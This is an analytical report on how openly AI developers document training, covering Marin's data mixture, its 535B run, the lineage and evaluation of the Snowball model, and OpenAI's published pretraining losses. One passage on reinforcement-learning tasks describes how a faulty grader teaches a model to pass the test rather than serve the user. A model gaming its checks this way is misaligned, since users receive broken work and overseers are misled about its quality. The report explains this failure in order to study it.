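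The larger danger is that a whole source disappears. In one version of Marin's token table, which totals about 18 trillion tokens rather than 25 trillion, NVIDIA's datasets make up more than half. If NVIDIA withdrew them, Marin's catalogue would still be public, but nobody could use it to rebuild anything close to the original mixture. Marin's reliance on upstream datasets gives a few companies some control over whether its research can be repeated.

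There are compromises between hosting everything and hosting nothing. BigScience gave researchers who applied access to restricted parts of ROOTS. Marin could also publish the identifiers of all the documents it used. Because Datakit computes them from the text, an outsider could download the sources, recompute the identifiers and count the missing documents. Somebody who already had a copy of a withdrawn document could check whether it had been in the training data. Neither use would require Marin to republish anyone's text. Marin's policy seems defensible for a project whose main product is a recipe that others can reuse, but publishing the identifiers would make the policy much less of an obstacle to outside checkers.

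### What a list of sources leaves out

Other laboratories have already decided which pages to keep in the web datasets that Marin downloads with Datakit. Marin trained its 8B model mostly on NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC for about half the run, from 4.78 to 11.1 trillion tokens, and the sources for the 535B model include later versions of the same dataset.

The original Nemotron-CC, which has 6.3 trillion tokens of English text, shows how much processing can happen before a dataset enters a training mixture. According to NVIDIA, the company removed exact and near duplicates, used several models to classify pages by quality, and discarded more text with rules and perplexity filters. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model predicts poorly, which eliminates garbled pages but may also remove unusual dialects or experimental poetry. A line that gives only the dataset's name, licence and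 size omits all of this. Outsiders can look further into Nemotron-CC because NVIDIA's *Building Nemotron-CC, A High-Quality Trillion Token Dataset for LLM Pretraining* announced that the company had made the pipeline's code public. For a source without public code, they have to rely on its publisher's description.

Licences are also limited, because a licence for a web dataset may cover the work of compiling it without settling the rights of everyone who wrote the pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects only public-domain and openly licensed text, from 30 sources. Its developers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text, one for 1 trillion tokens and one for 2 trillion, and they performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models of that size. Marin also uses parts of the Common Pile, but they account for only about 4 percent of the tokens in the version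 of the table described above, so a run of 18 trillion tokens could not rely on them alone without repeating the text many times.

Models wrote a large share of the rest. Nemotron-CC contains about 2 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Marin's table marks synthetic sources, and in that version they come to about 6 trillion tokens, a third of the total. Another 1.5 trillion tokens are machine translations into English. The mark doesn't show which model wrote the text, what prompts it received or what mistakes it tends to make, though some entries name their source. Two, for example, contain output from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI has not released the training data for those models, so if someone outside the company traced a behavior of Marin's model to gpt-oss text, they couldn't trace it back any further through the data.

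It is also hard to tell how much hazardous material, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, remains in the mixture. Wojdyla's design document has steps for quality, topics and duplicates, but none for dangerous content. The document predates the run by five months, so the pipeline may have changed, but Held's later summary doesn't list such a step either. Marin appears to have described no separate screening for hazardous text, though upstream publishers may have removed some of it.

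The filters that Marin describes are poor substitutes for one that removes dangerous knowledge. A careful virology paper is likely to score highly for quality, and if the benchmarks include biology questions, the regression may increase the weight of the bucket that contains it. One version of the token table lists two datasets under "safety", "moral education" and "refuseweb", with about 10 billion tokens between them. Judging by the names, they are meant to teach a model better behaviour, not to remove dangerous knowledge, and the table does not show whether the 535B run used them.

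Other developers have tested the effects of filtering hazardous text before pretraining. Because Marin is open, outsiders can find out what its data contains without waiting for Marin to run a similar test. They could download the largest sources and run a classifier for hazardous biology over them. With 23 trillion tokens, that would be a substantial project, but they could start with a random sample from the science topics in the highest quality band.

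## The Marin 535B run from launch to the end of pretraining

Marin started training its 535-billion-parameter model in mid-August 2026 and finished pretraining on 5 November, almost four weeks before the date it had announced. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing time. According to Hall, the cloud company CoreWeave delivered the chips several weeks early. Before launch, the team had to move all its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's.

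| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Marin has the use of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips |
| Mid-August | Training starts |
| 2 September | Open Athena announces the run and expects pretraining to end on 1 December |
| 5 November | Pretraining ends after 18 trillion tokens |
| 9 November | Dial publishes the reasoning behind the design |

Counting the planned 80 days of training back from 5 November gives a start date of 17 August. That fits Hall's remark on 3 September that the run had begun a couple of weeks earlier, and Huxiu's report of 25 August, which quotes Percy Liang as announcing a launch the week before. If the date is right, preparation took about a month, slightly longer than the planned 25 days.

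### A cautious design for a fixed deadline

Dial describes three aims. The team wanted to train a large mixture of experts predictably, to produce the best model it could train on those chips by December, and to have a base for later work on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The last aim favoured a fairly conventional architecture, since published findings about reinforcement learning are more likely to hold for a model that resembles the ones other researchers have used.

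Dial's case for caution depends on what the model is for. A company that wants to be its customers' first choice gains little from a model slightly worse than the best available, but a model meant to approach the frontier loses value only gradually as its quality drops. Marin could therefore accept a somewhat weaker model, but a run that failed or was still unfinished in December would have been a serious loss.

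Because of the deadline, the team asked every week whether to launch or to spend another week making the software faster. If 80 days remain for training, a week of tuning leaves 73, so the tuning has to make the software about 10 percent faster to break even. Engineers can add some improvements during a run instead of delaying the launch, as Marin did when it replaced part of its software.

The chips and the deadline roughly fixed the amount of computation, which the team had to divide between active parameters and tokens. With half as many active parameters, Marin could have trained on 36 trillion tokens, but it had only about 23 trillion after removing duplicates, so it would have had to repeat much of the text. With twice as many, it could have trained on only 9 trillion tokens, and the finished model would have needed roughly twice as much computation to run. The chosen design used about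 780 tokens per active parameter. Marin's 129B model used about 60 and Snowball about 5,000, so by this measure the new run fell between two earlier ones that had gone well.

The model is shallow for its size, with 48 layers that each represent a token as 6,144 numbers. A chip has to finish one layer before it can start the next, so a few wide layers usually keep it busier than many narrow ones. Three of every four layers use only the last 2,048 tokens, and the fourth can use all the preceding text. This lets the model draw on long documents with less computation than if every layer used the full text.

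### Three faults that preparation exposed

The rarest fault was in the output layer, a matrix that turns the model's internal numbers into a raw score for each possible next token. Marin's optimizer keeps the norm of this matrix fixed. The norm measures the matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Several chips hold parts of the matrix, so each adds up its own squares, and the software combines the sums. On the Nvidia chips, a standard library function occasionally combined these sums incorrectly, and the matrix collapsed. If the software calculates a norm ten times too large, for instance, and divides by it, the matrix shrinks to a tenth of its proper size. The model's scores then move closer together, and it becomes much less certain about every prediction.

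The fault occurred in one run out of ten, and then only about once in 10,000 steps, so a single trial of 5,000 steps would have had only about a 4 percent chance of revealing it. If the 535B run had been affected, the fault would have occurred roughly 39 times. The engineers replaced the library function with an explicit calculation that specifies how the chips combine their parts.

The same fixed-norm rule caused the problem with the embedding table, which converts tokens into lists of numbers and was close to failure at the planned learning rate. The team exempted the table from the rule and used an ordinary optimizer for it. The test model that revealed the gradient spikes needed only 9 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/300,000 of the main run's computation, so checking how close a setting was to failure took very little compute.

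The remaining fault was that the raw scores could grow too large. The standard formula that turns them into probabilities depends only on the differences between them, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to prevent such a drift, and very large scores eventually make training unstable. In long trials, the scores grew even though the output matrix had a fixed norm, because a separate multiplier on the matrix's inputs kept increasing.

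The remedy was z-loss, which adds this term to the loss:

penalty = 0.0001 × (ln Σ e^z)²,

where z stands for the raw score of each possible token and the sum covers all of them. If the logarithm is 10, the penalty is 0.01, which hardly affects training. If it reaches 100, the penalty is 1, and the optimizer has a strong reason to bring the scores down. The instability appeared only in models trained on far more tokens than is optimal for their size, so a short trial would probably have missed this fault as well.

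### Dropped tokens and short documents

In a mixture of experts, the chips have to exchange much more information than in a dense model. Marin spreads the 384 experts in each layer over many chips, so each token's numbers have to be sent to the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and the results sent back. This exchange is called an all-to-all. Marin reduces the traffic by compressing each token's numbers to half their length before sending them.

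The router may send far more tokens to one expert than to another. To stop a chip from running out of memory, training software usually limits how many tokens each expert can process and drops the rest. The model still learns to predict a dropped token, but the token skips that expert in that layer. If this happens often, the model trains on many tokens without using all the experts the router chose for them.

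Suppose four experts can each accept 300 tokens, and a batch contains 1,000. If the batch comes from a hundred short documents on different subjects, the router might send the experts 270, 240, 250 and 240 tokens, which all fit. If it comes from two long chemistry papers, the router might send 460 tokens to one expert. That expert would drop 160 of them while the other three still had room.

This is why Marin began with short pieces of text. Each step's batch of 46.1 million tokens holds about 11,000 pieces of 4,000 tokens, about 2,800 pieces of 16,000, or about 700 pieces of 65,000, which is fewer than one per chip. In an earlier Marin experiment that Huxiu describes, the share of dropped tokens rose from about 7 percent to about 40 percent as the length increased from 4,000 to 65,000 tokens. A new method of spreading the experts over the chips reduced the share to about 3 percent at 4,000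 tokens, but Marin warned that it might again be too high at 65,000.

The two shared experts in each layer limit the damage from dropping because they process every token. Huxiu reports that they account for about a third of the experts' computation, so a token would still get that third even if all eight of its chosen experts dropped it.

Avoiding drops altogether is difficult in JAX, the software library that Marin uses, because JAX prepares a program in advance for arrays of fixed size, while the number of tokens each chip receives depends on the router's choices during the run. AMD's *Dropless MoE Training in JAX with Primus-Turbo* reports that an attempt to train without a limit, using JAX's built-in routine for uneven groups of tokens, ran out of memory at about 444 gibibytes, even with the smallest batch on each chip.

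Other developers were working on the same problem. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes a program that the coding company Cursor uses to train its models on the same type of 72-chip rack. They found that the expert layers could take up more than half of training time, so their program combines communication and calculations in one operation. Hall credits Mark Muchane, who had joined Marin only weeks before the launch, with bringing in a version that drops no tokens.

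### Five changes during the run

The dashed lines on Dial's plot of the training loss mark five changes. The team switched to a "ragged" all-to-all, which lets chips exchange unequal numbers of tokens. It updated the data mixture and later moved to a second phase of the mixture. It also lengthened the training sequences twice, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. The ragged all-to-all probably made the longer sequences practical, since Marin had expected its original communication method to drop too many tokens at that length.

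Each change can affect the curve differently, even if the model itself is no better or worse immediately afterwards.

| Change | Effect to expect on the training loss | Evidence needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Ragged all-to-all | Little or no jump, then perhaps a slightly lower loss because fewer tokens skip their experts | The share of dropped tokens and the time per step, before and after |
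| Data mixture update and second phase | A step up or down, because the new text is harder or easier to predict | Loss on a fixed set of texts that stays the same throughout |
| Longer pieces of text | Usually a drop, because the model can use more of what came before | Loss at each position in a document, and tests that require information from far back |

The 535B run used the same number of tokens per step throughout, so an outsider can rule out a change in batch size as the cause of a bend in the loss curve. The curves from Marin's 8B and 32B runs are harder to read because the team changed the batch size in both, and larger batches affect how smoothly the loss falls.

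A visible step in a loss curve is often harmless. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in three phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion, and reports clear transitions between phases but no spikes. A harmful change can also go unnoticed in the curve, because training loss may fall if a new data mixture contains easier text, even while the model gets worse at everything else.

The learning rate also affects the curve. Marin raised it over the first 1 percent of the run, or about 3,900 steps, and then lowered it steadily to 5 percent of its peak. Loss generally falls further as the learning rate declines, so someone watching in September could not have predicted the final loss by drawing a line through the existing points. The scaling ladder was a better guide because, according to Huxiu, Marin could also use it to predict the loss at intermediate stages.

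About two weeks after the launch, Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well". Hardware failed, but the system restarted by itself, and the team had not needed to set up an on-call pager. Meta's engineers, by contrast, had restarted OPT-175B by hand dozens of times.

### What an outsider can calculate

Marin published enough figures to check several of its statements. For example, a run of 18 trillion tokens takes about 390,000 steps, while the 18.75 trillion in Liang's announcement would take about 407,000, so readers can tell from the final step number which total Marin used.

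Step counts on known dates also give the run's speed. Finishing 390,000 steps in 80 days means averaging about 4,900 a day, or one every 18 seconds. Finishing on the announced date of 1 December would have required only about 3,700 a day from 17 August. Anyone who noted the step number on two dates in September could have calculated whether the run was ahead of schedule. The number of steps per day would show whether Marin had announced a cautious deadline or made the run faster along the way, which can't be determined from the start and end dates alone.

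The average speed of each chip follows from Huxiu's figure for the total computation:

2.7 × 10^24 ÷ (768 chips × 80 days × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 5.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

Nvidia rates a GB200 chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for BF16 arithmetic, so the run achieved about 20 percent of the rated speed if it used that format. This estimate is rough, and the average speed would be about 8 percent lower if training began a week earlier. Huxiu also reports 11 racks of 72 chips, or 792 in total, of which 24 may have been spares.

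By comparison, Olmo 3 32B's pretraining used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 980,000 chip-hours, which works out to about 30 percent of the rated speed of its H100 chips. A lower figure for Marin isn't surprising, because Olmo 3 is dense, so its chips don't have to send tokens to experts. Marin also had to write its own software for sending those tokens, because it found nothing fast enough for JAX on Nvidia chips.

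Developers usually log a similar percentage, called model FLOP utilisation, for each step. The logged figure covers only the time when the model is training, whereas the 20 percent also includes any stoppages, so an outsider can compare the two to estimate lost time. If the log averaged 25 percent, for example, the run would have lost about a fifth of its 80 days. Dial writes that the utilisation the team could achieve in practice influenced the design more than anything else.

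All these calculations use Marin's own figures for tokens, chips and dates, so they would more easily reveal a careless exaggeration than a consistent set of false numbers.

### What the curve hides

Each point on the loss curve is an average over tens of millions of tokens, so even a large change in a subject that makes up little of the data is almost invisible. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from chemistry papers, and the model's loss on them falls from 2.5 to 1.5. This large improvement lowers the overall loss by only 0.001, which random differences between batches could easily hide.

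A curve also omits whatever happened before its first point. Arcee says its main run was smooth once it had "stability dialed in", which implies it had to solve some problems first. If the Marin team had been lucky in its trials and never found the fault in the output layer, its curve would look much the same. Outsiders know about the fault because Dial links to the public discussion of it.

### Whether the run met its forecast

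The last point on Dial's curve does not show whether Marin's forecast was accurate. The forecast was for the loss on Paloma, while the curve shows the loss on training text, whose mixture and length changed during the run. Press coverage up to early December appears to include no final Paloma score, so it is too early to count the 535B run among Marin's successful forecasts. The run finished early, which is evidence of good engineering but not of the scaling law's accuracy.

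Even a Paloma loss close to the forecast would need careful interpretation, because Open Athena had said in advance that the team would keep improving the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast was 2.00 and the final loss is 1.99. The forecast appears to be off by half a percent, but if the original recipe would have reached 2.05 and the changes lowered the loss by 0.06, the forecast for that recipe was 2.4 percent too low. The improvements would have hidden most of the error and made the scaling law look much more reliable than it was.

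The five changes complicate the comparison to different degrees. A communication method that only makes the run faster should leave the loss at a given step unchanged, but one that also stops the model from dropping tokens may lower it. A new data mixture can raise or lower the Paloma score, depending on how closely its text resembles the test text. Longer training texts may help on long Paloma documents and do little for short ones.

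Marin could separate these effects at a modest cost by retraining one of the ladder models with the same changes at the same points in its training, then comparing the result with the original small model. This would give a revised forecast for the recipe Marin actually used, but it would count as a prediction only if the team published it before the final score.

The alternative is to return to a checkpoint from just before a change and continue briefly with the old settings. A thousand steps would take about five hours on all 768 chips. That would show the immediate effect of the change at full scale, but not whether the effect lasted until the end of training. Outsiders who can't afford either experiment can still use the dated record to see which changes came before an unexpected improvement.

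By early December, Marin did not appear to have announced benchmark results, a post-trained version, or a release date for the 535B model. Huxiu had reported in August that post-training would follow pretraining. In late October, a week before pretraining ended, Feuer described the project's first release of a post-trained mixture-of-experts model, the much smaller Snowball.

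## Marin Snowball: extending the public record to post-training

A single curve can summarise most of pretraining but not post-training, because developers start many short runs from the same model, combine a few of the results and abandon most of the others. They judge each version on many tests, and the results often conflict. Feuer, who joined Marin to work on post-training, compares it to a hedge maze and pretraining to a marathon.

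Much of the post-training data also doesn't exist until the work is under way. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes a process with many rounds. In each, the current model writes new answers, another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the next version. So a list of datasets, though informative about pretraining, would leave out much of what the model learned from in post-training.

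Lambert (2026) says in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training took only 18 months to go from a fairly light process to the main source of progress in leading models.

Snowball is Marin's first serious attempt to document post-training. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active. The team pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens and released version 0.1 on 29 October 2026.

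### A small model designed for reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model writes huge numbers of answers, so faster generation makes every experiment cheaper. Feuer reports that this influenced Snowball's design, although it conflicted with other aims. The team also wanted to use few arithmetic operations, train fast on the Google chips it had, and keep the model stable through a run that was unusually long for a model of its size. After pretraining, the team extended the model to handle 262,000 tokens at once, according to Hall.

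Snowball's base model scores higher than Marin 32B on the tests Marin used at the 32B model's launch, with a sixteenth of the active parameters and a tenth of the training computation. The 6 × N × D rule gives the same computation ratio. Snowball needs more memory because a computer has to store all 67 billion parameters, even though it uses few of them for each token.

### Fourteen models behind one release

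Marin recorded the data, code, experiments and design decisions for each of the more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The ancestry of version 0.1 contains 14 models connected by 15 links, which represent four techniques.

| Technique | What the developer does | What a useful record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to predict example answers, token by token | The examples, their origin and their order |
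| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Has the model attempt tasks that a program can check, and makes successful attempts more likely | The tasks, the checking program, and the model's attempts and scores |
| Final-token preference optimisation | Stops an answer at a chosen point and makes a preferred next token more likely than a rejected one | The unfinished answers and both tokens |
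| Model merging | Combines the parameters of two or more models without further training | The parent models and the formula |

There are more links than models because of merging. If each model had only one parent, 14 models could have at most 14 links, so Snowball or at least one of its ancestors must have more than one parent.

Such a record would be useful if, for example, a developer fine-tuned a base model to get version A, then trained two separate versions from A and merged them.

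| Version | Parents | Technique | Mathematics | Computer tasks | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| B | A | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 65 | 18 | 52 |
| C | A | Supervised fine-tuning on computer tasks | 48 | 35 | 58 |
| D | B and C | Merging | 61 | 31 | 56 |

Version D is much better than A at mathematics and computer tasks but slightly worse at writing. Someone who had only A and D could see the decline in writing but would not know where to look for its cause. With the whole lineage, they can see that most of the decline first appeared in B and examine B's tasks and checking program. The same method works for a change in conduct, such as a new habit of agreeing with everything the user says, if someone tests each version for it.

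Declines like this were common in the real lineage. Feuer writes that each generation improved overall, but that most versions got worse on at least some benchmarks.

Merging makes it harder to trace the causes of a model's behavior. The simplest method averages each parameter across the parent models, and the result may behave in a way that neither parent does. The label on one comparison that Feuer links to, dated 15 October, suggests that Marin also tried DARE. This method calculates how each parent's parameters differ from those of a common ancestor, then deletes a random share of these differences. It enlarges the rest to compensate, doubling them if it deleted half, and adds them to the ancestor's parameters. To repeat such a merge exactly, an outsider would need to know which differences the software deleted, or the random seed that determined them.

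The number of attempts also affects how to read the final scores. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, and each one's overall score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 points too high, because the developer picked the luckiest version. The real effect is probably smaller for Snowball, since its versions were not all equally good and averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error. But readers can't allow for the effect without knowing how many versions a developer tried, and most developers don't publish that number.

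Feuer says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and on Discord, a chat service. He promised a full technical report in November covering the software, code and data, but as of early December it did not appear to have been published. Without it, an outsider has to piece the method together from Marin's map of versions, discussion threads and chat messages, which is much harder than following the instructions Google's engineers had for Olmo 3.

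By Feuer's account, Snowball was the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, used a form of supervised fine-tuning to make Snowball better at using the command line. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre trained it to correct its own mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also at Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and trained a version that specialises in programming. Some contributors described their work on their own websites.

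### What the evaluation policy found

Marin published an evaluation policy for its post-trained models so that anyone can check its claims about them. Under that policy, Feuer estimates that Snowball is about as good as OpenAI's gpt-oss models and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, a gap near the upper end of that range.

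The policy ranks the models on each benchmark and then averages the ranks, with lower numbers being better. Snowball's mean rank is 8.13 and that of gpt-oss is 8.93. To decide whether such a gap could be chance, Marin used a standard statistical test, the Nemenyi test, which calculates a critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) ÷ 6N).

Here k is the number of models, N is the number of benchmarks, and q is a constant that depends on k and on the accepted false-positive rate, which Marin set at 5 percent. The critical difference was 4.14, and the gap between Snowball and gpt-oss is 0.80, about a fifth of that. The critical difference shrinks with the square root of N, so with the same models, Marin would need roughly 27 times as many benchmarks for a gap of 0.80 to be significant.

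The result is therefore no evidence that Snowball is better than gpt-oss. It is also only weak evidence that the two are equal, since a true gap of several ranks in either direction would fit the data. The Nemenyi test is strict because it corrects for comparisons between every pair of models, so a direct test of these two might find a difference that it misses. Mean ranks also ignore the size of each win, so winning by a tenth of a point counts as much as winning by twenty points.

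Marin also compared the models after adjusting for the computation used to train them. Snowball then had the best mean rank, 5.18, against 8.29 for the smaller gpt-oss model, which has 20 billion parameters. But its lead over the second-best model was not statistically significant, and Feuer calls the science behind this adjustment immature. He presents the adjustment mainly as a way to improve forecasts of test scores.

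The public procedure may be more useful than the ranking. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that developers often publish scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and software behind them. He thinks the scores alone give too simple a picture. Those published in one week of September could suggest that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was better at programming as an agent than OpenAI's GPT-6, and far better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

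Marin's evaluation guide describes software that keeps much of this information. It saves a separate record of every evaluation, with the model's configuration, the test settings and the hardware. For agent tasks, it also saves each step the model took. If the testing system breaks down during a task, the software leaves the attempt ungraded, whereas a model that finishes and fails gets a zero. Counting breakdowns as failures would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

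Marin also built LM-Marina, in which AI agents compare models in the style of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The team hoped it would reveal weaknesses that the fixed benchmarks miss.

### No sign of safety tests

Neither Feuer's account of the evaluation policy nor Marin's evaluation guide mentions a safety test. The guide's ready-made groups of tests measure the model's ability in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and agent work, including medical and financial tasks. None is labelled as a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. The full policy or Snowball's model card, the description published with the model, may include tests that these two documents omit, so the omissions don't show that Marin ran no safety tests.

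Marin stated explicitly in the model card for its earlier 32B model that the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation" and is not intended for fully autonomous use. Safety tests would matter more for Snowball, because contributors trained versions of it to carry out tasks on a computer. Outsiders can test the released model and any intermediate versions that Marin has published.

### Why reinforcement learning data is scarce

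Feuer says that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is publicly available. Hall explains the shortage by pointing out that pretraining uses documents, while post-training uses tasks. People have written documents for centuries and put them online for decades, but they have rarely preserved tasks in a form that someone else can attempt.

A task for reinforcement learning needs a world, an intent, tools and a grader. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. The world is the program's code before the bug fix, together with the other software it needs to run. The intent is the user's report of the crash, the tools include a command line, and the grader is a test that passes only if the calendar works. After the model tries to fix the bug, the developer can restore the original code and let the model try again. Most human work can't be reset this way, because events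 such as a negotiation or a visit to a doctor change the people involved.

Hall considers software the important exception because developers already keep old versions of code, bug reports and tests. Turning these records into tasks is still difficult. His example is SWE-bench, a benchmark whose creators started with pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code).

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
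| Pull requests from 12 projects in the Python language | just over 90,000 |
| Accepted changes that were linked to a reported issue and altered a test | 11,407 |
| Tasks that would actually run | 2,294 |

OpenAI later hired 93 experienced programmers to review 1,699 of those tasks. They flagged more than two thirds for problems such as vague instructions or unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. An audit then found that about a sixth of the 500 were broken. If the unreviewed tasks were of similar quality, about one in 160 pull requests produced a sound task.

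These figures come from a benchmark, whereas a training set can tolerate some impossible tasks. A faulty grader is more harmful. If the calendar test checks only one date, a model can pass by writing code that handles only that date. Reinforcement learning then makes such shortcuts more likely, and the model may learn a general habit of satisfying the test instead of the user. Anyone trying to explain that habit later would need both the task and the grader.

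Some post-training data is public, including Ai2's Dolci collection for Olmo 3 and the agent records in Marin's own pretraining mixture. But records of someone else's attempts are mainly useful for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs a working environment in which the model can make its own attempts. Lambert shares Marin's complaint and lists open environments for reinforcement learning among the most neglected research questions.

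The shortage puts open developers in a difficult position. According to Feuer, other new AI companies have bought closed datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams to build private training software. An open developer that did the same could still publish its model's lineage, settings and every checkpoint, but if the contract kept the tasks secret, outsiders couldn't find out what the model had been rewarded for. Marin avoided this by building Snowball's post-training in the open. This may be partly why Snowball is behind the best models of its size, although its developers also have far fewer people and chips than the largest companies.

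Anyone can run the graders for programming tasks, but a program can't easily check whether a model was honest about its uncertainty or responded well to a frightened user, so developers often have another model judge the answers. Lambert also lists character training, which shapes a model's personality, among the neglected questions, including how it affects safety and trust. To explain how a model learned to behave in these ways, a public record would have to include the judging model, its instructions, and the answers it scored.

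## OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft: partial disclosure by closed developers

The largest AI companies rarely publish anything like Marin's records, but three of them disclosed part of their training in 2026. In June, Microsoft described at length how it trained one model, MAI-Thinking-1. On 22 November, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models without explaining how it trained them. Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve.

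### OpenAI's thirteen losses

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly draw on one process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. He wants developers to compare how well their models predict and to use the results in shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. People in the field call this deliberate slowing "pacing".

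Two news sites, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), give some of the figures:

| Model | Loss L | e^(−L) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

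The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual next tokens. Small differences multiply over a passage. A model whose loss is 0.15 lower gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3 million (e^15) times as high.

The link between loss and particular abilities is clear only in hindsight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

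OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. It kept that text private, along with the models' sizes, training data and computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praises the disclosure but would have liked the losses plotted against computation. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell whether a lower loss came from a larger run or a better method. They also can't recompute the losses without both the private text and the base models.

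### What a private codebase can measure

*GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by Glenn Lockwood, quotes OpenAI staff who called the company's internal codebase their best held-out test because they know it isn't public. That is a good reason to use it, since training data can easily include a public test such as Paloma. But OpenAI's figure covers only one company's code, while Paloma covers 546 domains. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (*Paloma*, 2023) designed it because evaluations commonly report a single perplexity for text that mixes many kinds of language.

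A test on code favours models that trained on more code. If OpenAI doubled the share of code in its data mixture, the loss on its codebase would probably fall, even if the new model knew less about medicine. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores rather than losses because their models had trained on different data. OpenAI's 13 models span about four years and presumably differ in their training data too.

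Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the old tokenizer cut a line of code into 10 tokens, for example, GPT-4's average loss of 0.91 per token would add up to 9.1 for the line. If the new tokenizer cut the same line into 9 tokens, GPT-4o's average of 0.904 would add up to only 8.1. GPT-4o's total loss on the line would then be 11 percent lower, although the two published averages are almost the same.

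Even with the same text and tokenizer, the model with the lower loss is not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident new model will have worse perplexity unless its accuracy also rises enough. Suppose a model must choose between two possible tokens. If it always gives its top choice a probability of 80 percent and is right 80 percent of the time, its loss is 0.50. A new model that is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its top choice a probability of 98 percent has a loss of 0.60, because the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

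### METR's sevenfold acceleration

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis two days after OpenAI's post. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. With t measured in years from the breakpoint and L₀ as the loss there, the lines are

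L = L₀ − 0.022 × t before the breakpoint, and L = L₀ − 0.156 × t after it.

The loss therefore fell 7.1 times as fast after February. At the new rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The fit excludes an internal model shown on OpenAI's chart.

The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. With so few models, each one can affect the estimate considerably. GPT-4 came out within a year of GPT-3.5 with a loss about 0.08 lower, several times the 0.022 a year that METR fitted to the whole early period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had about the same loss. Leaving GPT-3.5 out of the fit would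 make the early line flatter and the later acceleration look larger.

### Was it a backlog?

In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) criticised METR for leaving out an explanation based on public information. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated improvements together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to train successively larger models. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", but does not claim that it is certainly right.

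There is other evidence of a delay. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI had found it quicker to improve post-training than to build on a model as large as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than the later o3 and GPT-5.2, and about the same loss as GPT-5.5. So part of the fall in loss in 2026 returned OpenAI's models to a level they had reached in February 2025.

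Such a backlog does not explain the whole break. Measured from GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.066 a year, still three times METR's early rate. The remaining improvement could come from delayed research, as gw suggests, or from new research that happened to go well.

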